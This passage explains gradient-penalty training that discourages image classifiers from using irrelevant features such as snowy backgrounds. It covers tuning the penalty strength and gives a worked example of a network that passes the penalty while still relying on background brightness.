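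When nobody knows which pixels to mark as irrelevant, they propose training a network, marking the pixels with the largest gradients, and training another. Repeating this gives several networks that use different features, and an expert can choose between them. On the colour images, the second network found the top-row rule, and the third did no better than chance because there was no other rule to find. The method still depends on an expert recognising a bad reason in a map, which was difficult for people in the user studies.

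The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, also needs tuning. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing it so that the penalty is about as large as the ordinary loss. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) repeats this advice. It describes the method as using integrated gradients, but its formula uses the ordinary gradient.

A more serious limit is that a network can satisfy the penalty without giving up the background. Suppose its "wolf" score includes a term that depends on the brightness $b$ of the background:

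$$10\,\big[\text{ReLU}(b - 0.4) - \text{ReLU}(b - 0.6)\big]$$

The term is 0 for grass with a brightness of 0.2 and 2 for snow with a brightness of 0.9. Its derivative is zero in both cases because the term changes only between brightnesses of 0.4 and 0.6. If no training image has a background in that range, the penalty on this term is zero throughout training, yet replacing snow with grass still lowers the score by 2. The gradient map would show a dark background before and after the swap. Because the penalty directly trains the network to have maps with dark backgrounds, a dark background is no longer good evidence that the network ignores the background, and checking whether the training worked requires another swap.
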